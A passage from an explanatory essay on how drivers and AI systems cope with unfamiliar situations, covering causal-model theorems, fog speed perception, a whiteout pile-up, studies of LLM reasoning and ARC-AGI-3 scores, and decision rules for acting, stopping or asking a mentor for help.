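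Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions there to see what happens. To judge the patients' risks well from the start, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

The theorem assumes an agent that does well after every local intervention, meaning any change made to one variable regardless of the values of the others, and after every random mixture of these interventions. No driver is that adaptable, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned only part of the causal model. Getting through one whiteout is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because a driver who slows down whenever anything looks odd would also get through it.

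The agent also knows which change has occurred. Causal knowledge is still necessary for an agent that isn't told, because an agent that can cope with a change without being told about it could also cope if told. But causal knowledge may not be enough when the agent has to identify the change itself. A driver who fully understands how ice affects a car may still go too fast after mistaking it for a wet road.

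The proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its score. Closing an icy pass fits this assumption because the closure doesn't affect the ice, but braking doesn't fit because it changes where the car will be a second later. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like braking. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a later paper on agents that pursue goals, shows that an optimal agent that considers only immediate results need not learn how likely each action is to lead to each new state. An agent that plans further ahead, such as a driver choosing a route to an exit, does need to learn this.

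The theorem also does not guarantee that training will provide the causal knowledge. Data from one set of conditions often fit several causal models equally well. In the earlier example of ice and brake lights, a learner with only the pooled figures may not be able to tell that the brake lights are an effect rather than a cause.

So the theorem supports Bengio's view of what information a highly adaptable system must have, but not his view of how the system must use it. The information may be spread through the system's habits, as in the authority's decisions, with no step that resembles deliberate reasoning.

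### Thinking in the time available

A vehicle moving at 100 km/h travels 28 m in each second spent deciding what to do. In *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, Wray, Jones and Laird (2025) ask how an agent could respond sensibly that quickly to situations outside its design scope (the range its developers planned for).

A situation can fall outside an agent's training in at least three ways. The agent may understand the situation but have no action for it, like a car that trained at under 100 mph and now has to go much faster. It may receive useful data but lack the right features to interpret them, as when a camera system that follows lane lines has had no training on snow and meets a snowy road. Or its sensors may miss the important fact, as when a car near a volcano can't distinguish lava from rock and so steers around both in the same way. General knowledge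 helps least in this third case, because nothing prompts the agent to use it.

Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for a good response. The agent has to survive without practising first, since one failure may destroy it. It has to cope with some actions that can't be undone, several goals at once, incomplete information and a changing world. It should act quickly or think longer as the situation demands, carry on with its task if it can, and improve after only a few such events.

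They find that no existing approach meets all eight criteria. Broad knowledge may still omit what matters, and long deliberation may finish too late. A fixed fallback, such as a drone returning to base, abandons the task and works only if its designers chose the right trigger and action. Returning to familiar conditions requires a way back, which a driver on a motorway may not have. A robot that plans until a time limit and then uses a fallback comes close, but its designers set the limit in advance, and the time available depends on the situation. A driver in a whiteout has less time to decide with a truck close behind than on an empty road.

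Their own proposal comes from appraisal theory, a psychological account of how emotions arise. The theory holds that people rapidly judge any situation on a few general scales, such as how novel and urgent it is, whether it helps or hinders their goals, and how much control they have. Wray and colleagues suggest that an agent could use similar judgements to choose how to make a decision. It would use a quick rule that is likely to be safe when a situation is novel, urgent and threatening, and would gather information and plan when the situation is novel but not urgent. In the whiteout, this might mean easing off the accelerator immediately and working out where to leave the road once the car has slowed.

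This is a hypothesis, and Wray and colleagues present no working system. The scales are general, but the agent still has to compute them from its sensor data. A car that can't detect the truck behind it may judge the situation less urgent than it is. Wray and colleagues also leave open whether an agent that learned in one field when to act fast and when to plan could apply that knowledge in another. The proposal therefore moves part of the generalisation problem into the appraisals, though judging how urgent a new situation is may well be easier than deciding what to do in it.

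### How well people do it

Wray and colleagues think human behaviour generally meets their requirements. Bengio told Hanson that people adapt well to changed conditions. Hanson said he didn't think they did, and Bengio replied that they were at least better at it than machines.

People have clearly succeeded in working out what to do from general knowledge in some cases. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) shows motorists in Japan in 2011 who met a tsunami wave on the road, made U-turns and drove away. Few of them can have practised this. But the problem was comparatively easy, because they could see the danger and the direction of escape.

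Skilled people often don't reason at length either. The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts and concluded that they mostly recognise a situation as a familiar kind and adapt a response they know (*Sources of Power*, 1998, cited by Wray and colleagues on decisions under pressure). This makes experience very valuable when there is little time, but performance in an emergency may therefore reveal little about a person's ability to handle something entirely new. An expert who mistakes one kind of situation for another may adapt the wrong response.

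People who don't recognise a situation sometimes repeat the same action. *Training design fostering the emergence of new meanings* (2020) describes an operator in an exercise who could not reach the two colleagues on call and did not understand why. He telephoned four times and became very stressed and confused. The paper suggests that such an exercise can prepare an operator for a real accident by providing a plausible picture of events and a workable response, such as sending a third person to check. This is a form of broader training, and it helps most if the real accident resembles the exercise.

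People may also reason well from poor information. The stopping-distance formula requires a speed, and a driver without a speedometer has to judge it by eye. *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops* (Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle, 1998) reported that drivers in fog seem to think they are going far more slowly than they are, and therefore speed up. *Foggy perception slows us down* (Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues, 2012) found instead that drivers in fog overestimate their speed and slow down.

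The difference lies in how the experimenters made the fog. According to Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, earlier studies had reduced the contrast of everything in the scene equally, which is more like looking through a misted windscreen. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Pretto and colleagues reproduced this by mixing each point of the image with grey, so that the share of the original colour remaining at distance d was

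α = e^(−f·d),

where f is the density of the fog. In their moderate fog, with f = 0.1, an object 10 m away kept 37% of its colour and one 30 m away only 5%. For comparison, they also made a uniform haze with the same overall contrast, in which everything kept 72%.

Ten experienced drivers learned to hold set speeds in a simulator and then tried to match them without a speedometer. They averaged 85 km/h in clear conditions and 71 km/h in severe fog, but 101 km/h in severe uniform haze. In another experiment, Pretto and colleagues reversed the fog so that near objects were faint and distant ones clear. Drivers averaged 104 km/h in the reversed fog, compared with 68 km/h in clear conditions.

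The two results are therefore compatible, and Pretto and colleagues reproduced the older one with their uniform haze. They suggest that fog hides the centre of the view but leaves the edges visible, where the road surface streams past. They had found earlier that masking the centre makes motion seem faster. Culham considers this explanation plausible but notes that the experiments didn't distinguish it from others, such as a direct effect of distance.

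Both illusions could occur in a whiteout. Blowing snow probably acts like fog, while snow or mist on the windscreen acts like the uniform haze, so the driver should trust the speedometer. Even the helpful illusion is far too weak to rely on. In the severe fog, where visibility was about 10 m, it reduced drivers' speed by 17%. At that visibility, the highest safe speed would be about 19 km/h even on a dry road with a grip of 0.7. The experiment doesn't show how fast people would drive in real fog, because the drivers were trying to match a speed rather than choose a safe one, and the simulated road was straight and had no traffic.

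Drivers can also misjudge distance. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* notes that driving too fast and following too closely are both more common in fog, and that researchers usually blame misjudged speed and a tendency to overestimate distances. A driver on packed snow who can see 20 m but thinks it is 40 m will believe that 36 km/h is safe, but the car needs 40 m to stop at that speed.

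A pile-up in western Michigan shows what can happen when many drivers face this problem together. On 19 January 2026, more than 100 vehicles crashed in blowing snow on Interstate 196, according to officials cited in Michigan Public's *I-196 shut down in west Michigan after 100-car pileup in whiteout conditions* (2026). The county sheriff's office reported no deaths and said between nine and 12 people were taken to hospital. These are first-day figures, and the state police cautioned that not every vehicle at the scene was involved (WSOC-TV, 2026). The sheriff said a vehicle had probably hit an articulated truck and set off a chain reaction, according to The Washington Times (2026), which also mentions ice on the road.

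FOX Weather's *Over 100 vehicles involved in I-196 pileup* (2026) reports that visibility in the area was down to a quarter of a mile, about 400 m. With a grip of 0.2, a driver at 100 km/h could stop within that distance. But conditions on the road itself were evidently worse in places. According to Stiles's *100 Car Pile Up In Michigan Due To Snow* (2026), one driver told reporters that he could barely see the cars ahead at 20 to 25 mph. At those speeds a car with the same grip needs 34 to 49 m to stop, so he may still have been going too fast even though he had slowed down a great deal.

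The same driver saw a truck slide sideways, expected a chain reaction and steered into a ditch. Newser reported that he heard the crashes minutes later. Leaving the road appears to have been a good decision, and he made it by predicting what the vehicles behind him would do.

A single pile-up shows that one driver's bad decision can endanger many who made good ones. A driver who follows the formula and travels at 23 km/h can still be hit by someone who doesn't. But one pile-up can't show how often people fail, because news reports leave out the drivers who slowed down in time or stayed at home.

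### Is this only experience again?

A sceptic could object that all of this is just past experience. The driver knows about ice and blinded drivers from earlier encounters with ice and fog. Klein's experts rely on recognition, and a driver who has memorised the Weather Service's advice needn't reason at all.

Habit and reasoning both draw on experience, but they reuse different parts of it. A driver acting from habit repeats an action, such as holding 100 km/h. The driver who works out a speed uses a relation between view, grip and speed that holds in snow as it did on sunny days. That relation permits 130 km/h with a long view and a dry road but only 23 km/h in the whiteout, so the driver can arrive at a new action from a relation they already knew.

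The relation can also be incomplete. Someone who learned to drive on flat land may leave out the slope of the road. On a 10% descent with a grip of 0.2, the slope cancels about half the available braking, so the safe speed is about 18 km/h instead of 23. To correct the formula, the driver has to go back to a more general principle, that gravity pulls the car downhill while friction holds it back. Reasoning therefore also works only in a limited range of situations, although that range is usually wider than a habit's.

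One correct response can't show whether a driver has memorised a speed or is using the relation. Somebody who had memorised "23 km/h in snow" would drive at the right speed in this whiteout. If the view shrank to 10 m, that person would continue at 23 km/h, while a driver using the relation would slow to 14 km/h. In smoke on a dry road, the memorised rule wouldn't apply, but the relation would give 33 km/h.

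## How far current AI models reason beyond their training

An examiner can check whether a driver has memorised "23 km/h in snow" by reducing visibility, but only if the examiner knows what the driver has practised. A driver who has practised at every visibility could pass from memory. Large AI models are similarly hard to test because nobody outside the companies that build them can list what their training data contained. A correct answer to a hard question may come from reasoning or from training on something very similar from the web.

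Researchers try to test models on problems absent from their training data in three ways. They can train a small model from scratch on data they made themselves, though a small model may not behave like a large one. They can alter a familiar problem, though the altered version may also have been in the training data. Or they can use problems that people wrote after the model's training ended, or that nobody has solved, though these may still resemble older ones.

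### Small models with known training data

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studies chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers invented a task that applies two kinds of operation to strings of letters. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. F2 moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question gives a string and two operations, and the model has to write the string after the first operation and then after both.

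When the test used the same pair of operations as training, the model got everything right. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs (F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1) and tested on F2 F2 got only 0.01% of its solutions right, even though its training had included both operations. When the test included an operation that was missing from training, no solutions were correct.

On F2 F2, the model always got the intermediate string right and almost always got the final one wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it was copying the most similar solution it knew. Whenever F2 comes first in the three training pairs, F1 follows, so "after F2, apply F1" fits every example as well as "apply whatever the question asks for". The same ambiguity arose between "follow the lane lines" and "stay on the road". The 0.01% success rate also fits this explanation, since both rules give the same answer for 26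 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, such as ANAN, or about 0.006%.

Correct final answers could also give the false impression that a model had generalised. A model trained only on F1 F2 got every final answer right on F2 F1, but every intermediate step wrong. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the model could carry them out in the order it knew. When the researchers introduced a third operation, for which the order does matter, a model trained on one order got nothing right on the other.

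Changes of length caused similar failures. A model trained on four-letter strings got none right with three or five letters, and when given the five letters IGLLQ it returned only four. Models trained on two operations in a row usually failed when a question required one or three. Adding or deleting symbols in the question also lowered accuracy, and adding them lowered it most.

The researchers also varied the size of their own models, from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. Larger models did better on new combinations of familiar operations, but size helped less as the questions moved further from the training data. They then trained two existing models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, further on the task. The table gives the share of questions on which each of these two models got both the steps and the answer right.

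| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question as in training | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Operation missing from training | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

A model that failed on a kind of example missing from its training quickly learned to handle it when about 15 in every 100,000 further training examples were of that kind. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that widens the training distribution slightly without teaching the model to reason. But the result also suggests that the model could already represent the right rule, and lacked only the few examples needed to rule out the wrong one.

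The paper supports its general claim, that the gap between training and test data governs how well this kind of reasoning works, with a bound:

test error ≤ training error + 2Δ + a sampling term.

Here Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. F2 F2 never occurs in training, so Δ is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 200%. This is too loose to predict failure, as is the bound of Ben-David and colleagues for the whiteout, so the claim rests on the experiments.

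Those experiments show that a model can write fluent steps without having learned the rule behind them, but they are weaker evidence about what a large model does with an ordinary question. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were trained for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, about three million in all, on a single format, so it is not surprising that they kept to it. The questions also contained only symbols, so the results don't show what either model would have done with an explanation of F1 and F2 in words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their task lacks much of the richness of natural language, and that they couldn't measure how far a question lies from a commercial model's training data.

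The variety of the training data probably also matters. CLIP, which was trained on a very wide range of images, seemed able to recombine familiar subjects and styles. Training on only three pairs of operations does much less to push a model to learn each operation separately.

### Familiar puzzles made harder

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, was an early test of models on altered problems. Zhao and colleagues cite it among the studies in which irrelevant phrases or changed symbols substantially lowered leading models' scores. Those models are long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

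Four of its six researchers went on to work on a more controversial test at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives

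moves = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 31 moves with five disks and 1,023 with ten, but the method is the same. If a model has learned the method, adding disks should make the solution longer without requiring a new idea.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of the same models that answer without extended reasoning. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used less text. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning versions did better. Both scored close to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which was about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

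Performance also differed between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are scarce on the web, so the training data may have included few of them.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests had measured the wrong thing. In the river puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The original study included such cases and counted failures to solve them against the models.

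Lawsen also argued that the models may have stopped because the answers were too long. A move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments models write in, so the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. In another person's replication, a model had written that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, they were nearly always right. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and conceded that most models had failed well before the limit.

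A revised version of the Apple paper accepts part of this criticism and considers only river puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It reports that models mostly fail starting at three pairs, even though that puzzle can be solved. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, it reports that the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. The length of the answer does not easily explain this error, because a model that stops early should leave a correct but unfinished list of moves.

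Occasional slips in carrying out a correct procedure are another possible explanation, but a constant rate of slips doesn't fit the figures well. At a constant rate, a model that made its first mistake after 40 moves on average would get about 1 move in 40 wrong, and would complete the 31 moves for five disks without a mistake only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed them almost every time. It also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks, before move 50, than with ten, where it made more than 100 correct moves. Larger puzzles evidently made each move less reliable, even though the rule for choosing the move was the same.

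Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. The copies rarely broke the rules, but often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress. A disadvantage of asking for a few moves at a time is that the model has to work out the plan again from a half-finished puzzle at each request.

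Results on the river puzzle were very different once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only cases with a solution. With a boat for four, the model reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. That can take 200 moves, but the same few crossings can be repeated until everyone is across. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. So the length of a solution was a poor guide to difficulty.

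The two sides were partly measuring different abilities. Writing a correct program for 15 disks shows that a model has a general method, though the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model may have memorised the program. Listing the moves shows whether the model can carry out the method over many moves without help. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs and other tools to test this second ability. A model that can run programs may not need this ability for the Tower of Hanoi, but it does need it for problems that nobody has yet turned into a program. All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about current models.

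### Measuring novelty by the complexity of the solution

A Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks looks much like one with three, so most measures of unfamiliarity would not flag it. Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, propose to define novelty by what the solution requires. Let C(x) be the complexity of the simplest correct solution to problem x. A problem is then out-of-distribution in complexity if

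C(x) > the largest C of any training problem.

A model generalises in this sense if it performs as well on problems more complex than those in its training as it does on simpler ones. For example, a system that has learned the Roman numerals I, V, X and XX might be given LXXXIX, which uses the same kind of rules but more of them. Similarly, a robot that has learned to put one block on another might have to clear the table and build a pyramid.

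The proposal separates complexity from length, since a short logic puzzle may take more steps to process than a long row of identical letters. It also goes further than tests of new combinations such as F2 F2, which use a limited number of familiar parts, because the complexity of a solution can keep growing. Samiei and colleagues conclude that more data alone can't solve the problem, since a test can always be more complex than anything in the training set. They think a model must be able to extend its own reasoning for as long as a problem requires.

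Applying the definition requires deciding how to measure complexity. Samiei and colleagues start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, and suggest practical substitutes such as the number of reasoning steps. These measures give very different results for the Tower of Hanoi. The 15-disk puzzle takes thousands of times more moves than the three-disk one, but the shortest programs for the two are nearly the same length because the same few lines solve both. The disagreement between Shojaee and Lawsen is similar, and the definition clarifies it but doesn't settle it.

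Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model knows how complex the problems in the model's training data get. Testers can get round this by creating problems that are more complex than any people are likely to have written down.

Samiei and colleagues suggest that a model guaranteed to generalise in complexity would handle every instance of a task perfectly. That seems too strong, because a system might do arithmetic of any length and still misread a number on a snow-covered sign. By a definition based on complexity, a whiteout may hardly count as new, because calculating a safe speed takes no more steps than deciding when to overtake. The driver's difficulty is recognising that the calculation is needed and finding the right values for it.

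### Games without instructions

Testing models on problems written after their training ended largely avoids the difficulty caused by secrecy about training data. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 papers of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, than on the 2024 papers. People did better on the 2025 papers, which suggests that those papers were no harder. One possible reason for the models' lower scores is that more of the 2024 questions were in their training data.

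*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which began with Chollet's puzzles, report the best scores only on tasks they don't publish. They also check that people can solve the tasks. At least two members of the public with no special training solved each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces puzzles with small video games. *Schema* (2026) describes them as grids of 64 by 64 squares in which the player has to discover the rules and goals, including what the buttons do, which object it controls and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules from earlier ones into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 that the organisers keep for their own tests and 55 for a competition.

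A player therefore has to explore, build a model of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists these as the abilities the games test. A driver in a whiteout needs much the same abilities, but the player can try things out without hurting anyone.

The score depends on how quickly the player learns. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisers compare the number of actions a model takes on each level it completes with a human baseline, and square the result:

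level score = (human actions / model's actions)².

A model that beats the baseline on a level can score up to 115% on it. If people need 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores 25%. If it takes 200, it scores 1%. A model could therefore complete every level and still score 1% overall, so a low score may mean that it can't solve the games or only that it explores wastefully.

When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, a figure that reflects later rescoring. In July the ARC Prize Foundation gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another.

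The difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work. A model that forgets why it took an action may have to repeat it to find out, and the scoring heavily penalises such repetition.

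OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings that raised the scores of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other condenses its conversations. With both enabled, Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", far above its 62.7% at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Many reports had contrasted the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison combined the effects of a better model and a better memory.

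The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models on the Standard harness. The 99.9% score is a better guide to what Astra can do when it keeps track of its own work, as a person playing the game would. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress over time. The scores also don't show how other companies' models would do with equally good memory.

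Researchers have also proposed bottlenecks other than memory. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 on hidden games in the offline competition, where entries run without network access and have nine hours to finish. Its subtitle attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception rather than planning. If that is right, some failures that look like poor reasoning begin with a poor description of what is on the screen, just as a whiteout is less familiar when described in pixels than in physical quantities.

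### Problems that nobody has solved

An open mathematical problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, so a correct proof is strong evidence that the model has produced something new. Mathematicians can also check the proof without knowing how the model found it. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is cut, loops can be chosen so that each link lies on exactly two of them.

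A new proof may still combine known techniques. Much human mathematics does the same, and this would be valuable generalisation, but it would not show that a model can solve problems that need new techniques. Companies also have good reason to publicise successes and say less about failed attempts. Testing models on a fixed list of problems corrects for this. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI has solved two of them on a fixed budget.

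Two out of 68 is a low rate, but failure on these problems is weak evidence against a model, since human mathematicians haven't solved them either. The rate also depends on the budget, and a newer model could quickly change it. Mathematics also differs from the whiteout in that a model can discard a thousand failed proofs before it finds one that works.

### What the rising scores mean

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on games that people can learn without instructions. OpenAI was puzzled that a model with a strong record in mathematics did so badly. Because the results are mixed, it is hard to say what any of them shows about reasoning in general.

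Some people take the rise in scores as evidence of general reasoning. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, calling Astra "a meaningful step change" in how models solve new environments and how efficiently they learn to do so. ARC Prize found that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The games were hidden and came without instructions, so Astra can't simply have memorised their solutions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

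According to Live Science, ARC Prize's organisers say that a near-perfect score on its games doesn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in a way that the real world is not. Pressing a button in such a game has the same effect each time, whereas braking on a snowy road may work at one moment and fail at the next, and how well it works also depends on what the driver behind does.

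Others think that scores are rising mainly because the training data now cover much more, and that models still do well near those data and badly far from them. Zhao and colleagues found that their larger models learned new cases faster once training included them, but failed, like the smaller ones, on cases far outside it. The results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 also fit this view. It scored 97.5% on the oldest ARC puzzles, which developers had known for years, and 30.16% on the games, which had been out for four months. But the two tests are scored differently, and part of the low score on the games may have come from the harness.

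The two explanations may be compatible. A model that trains on enough different games could learn a general way to approach them: try each button, note what changes, guess the rule and test it. Its success would depend on the coverage of its training, but it would also have learned something that works beyond the games it practised. The most informative test of how far this approach extends would be a new kind of task on the day it appears, with memory as good as the model normally has and scores for both completion and efficiency. Once a benchmark has been public for a few months, developers may have trained models on similar tasks, so a high score no longer distinguishes between the explanations.

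Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, question whether an overall verdict on how well AI models reason is possible. They reject the idea that minds can be ranked on one scale, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above. They treat general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Nobody has a principled way to weight those goals and environments, so two equally reasonable scales could rank the same systems differently. People seem generally intelligent partly because we judge them in environments that suit them. We would do badly in the deep sea, and we can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

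"Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" argues that AI is likely to be superhuman at some tasks, worse than people at others, and liable to make mistakes within its best subjects that few people would make. Neither a single foolish error nor an excellent result on one kind of test would then show whether a system has great general ability. People who score high on an IQ test may also have other abilities, but there is no reason to expect the same connection in a machine.

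Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. That combination would be odd in a person, but it may come from the training data. If larger river crossing puzzles are rare on the web, the model failed on a kind of problem it had seen few examples of, and someone who could read the data might not find the result strange.

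Chilson and Schwitzgebel object only to drawing broad conclusions from single results, so their argument doesn't make claims about AI impossible to refute, even though it seems to discount both failures and successes. Many tests spread over a particular kind of situation can still show how well a system handles that kind. An error can also matter a great deal without revealing anything about general intelligence. A system that proves new theorems but stops its car in front of a truck in a whiteout puts its passengers in danger, however intelligent it is.

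## Choosing an action when unsure

A driving system that has detected a whiteout and reasoned about it may still be unable to predict whether its usual driving will work. It can act by following its learned policy anyway, abstain by taking a fallback such as slowing down or stopping, or ask someone who may know better. The best choice depends on how likely the policy is to work and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

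### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that the learned policy will work. If it works, the system gains G, and if it fails, the system loses L. The fallback costs c either way. Acting is therefore better on average when

p · G − (1 − p) · L > −c,

which rearranges to

p > (L − c) / (G + L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that carrying on safely scores 1 for the time saved, a crash scores −100, and pulling into an empty lay-by scores −2. The car should then carry on only if p, the probability that it can do so safely, is above 98/101, or about 0.97. On a motorway in a whiteout, stopping may itself cause a crash. If that lowers the score for stopping to −30, the threshold falls to 70/101, or about 0.69. If p is 0.8, the car should therefore stop if it has the lay-by but keep going on the motorway.

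"Stop when unsure" is a good rule only where stopping does little harm. If stopping would do more harm than the failure it is meant to prevent, the threshold drops below zero, and the car should carry on however unsure it is. A car that becomes unsure halfway across a level crossing is in roughly this position. If a car has several fallbacks, c should be the harm done by the least harmful one, which in a whiteout is more likely to be slowing down than stopping.

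Asking carries a penalty, a, for the delay and the other person's time. If the helper always knows whether the policy would work, the car can follow the policy when it would and take the fallback when it wouldn't. Asking then beats acting if p is below 1 − a/(L − c), and beats the fallback if p is above a/(G + c). With the lay-by available and a = 0.5, the car should ask whenever p is between 17% and 99.5%. If a = 5, it should never ask, because stopping in the lay-by is better than asking. Good advice is more valuable on the motorway because the fallback is dangerous there, so even with a = 5 the car should ask when p is between 16% and 93%.

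The rule needs a well-calibrated estimate of p. A model that reports 98% confidence but is right only 60% of the time would pass the threshold of 0.97 and lose 39.4 on average, compared with 2 for the lay-by. Some of the chat models described earlier were about that overconfident.

Very large losses make the estimate harder still. If a failure means a loss of 10,000 and the fallback still means a loss of 2, the car should act only if the chance of failure is below about 3 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of that from testing alone, engineers would need about 10,000 trials in a row without a failure, and they have no trials of a new situation.

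### Mistakes that nobody can repair

A system could try to learn how often its policy works by using it and observing the results. Learning theorists judge such a system by its regret, the gap between the reward it collects and the reward a better policy would have collected. Suppose a system makes only one mistake, early on, and loses 100 units of reward. Its regret averages 0.01 per decision over 10,000 decisions, and 0.0001 over a million. The average loss from experimenting becomes negligible over enough decisions, provided the system can keep operating after the mistake.

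Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that most learning algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every behaviour to see what works. The theory behind them usually assumes that no action has irreversible effects, or that someone resets the world after each attempt. These assumptions can hold in a simulator but not for a car on a motorway.

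Plaut illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent first chooses between two actions without knowing where either leads. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that gives 0. The agent can never leave either state, so by the time it learns where an action leads, it can't use the information. Whatever rule the agent uses, it will choose wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in one of the two possible versions of the problem. In that version, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2, so its average regret per step never falls below 1/2.

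Plaut calls such errors irreparable rather than irreversible, because people can make up for some errors that they can't undo. A car that misses its exit in the snow can't recover the lost time, but it can take the next exit. A person can also sometimes repair an error that a machine can't. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an early method for robots to learn to detect and avoid states they can't leave, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help if they enter one. The method needed fewer human interventions than existing methods on a set of control tasks. Asking after the mistake is enough when someone can pick the object up, but a car in a whiteout has to ask before it crashes.

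### Learning with a mentor

In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell, an agent can ask a mentor before it acts, and the mentor shows what they would do. The payoff at each step is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe. These chances multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

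They show that if there is no limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour can be, an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, an agent can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic. Over a long enough period, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

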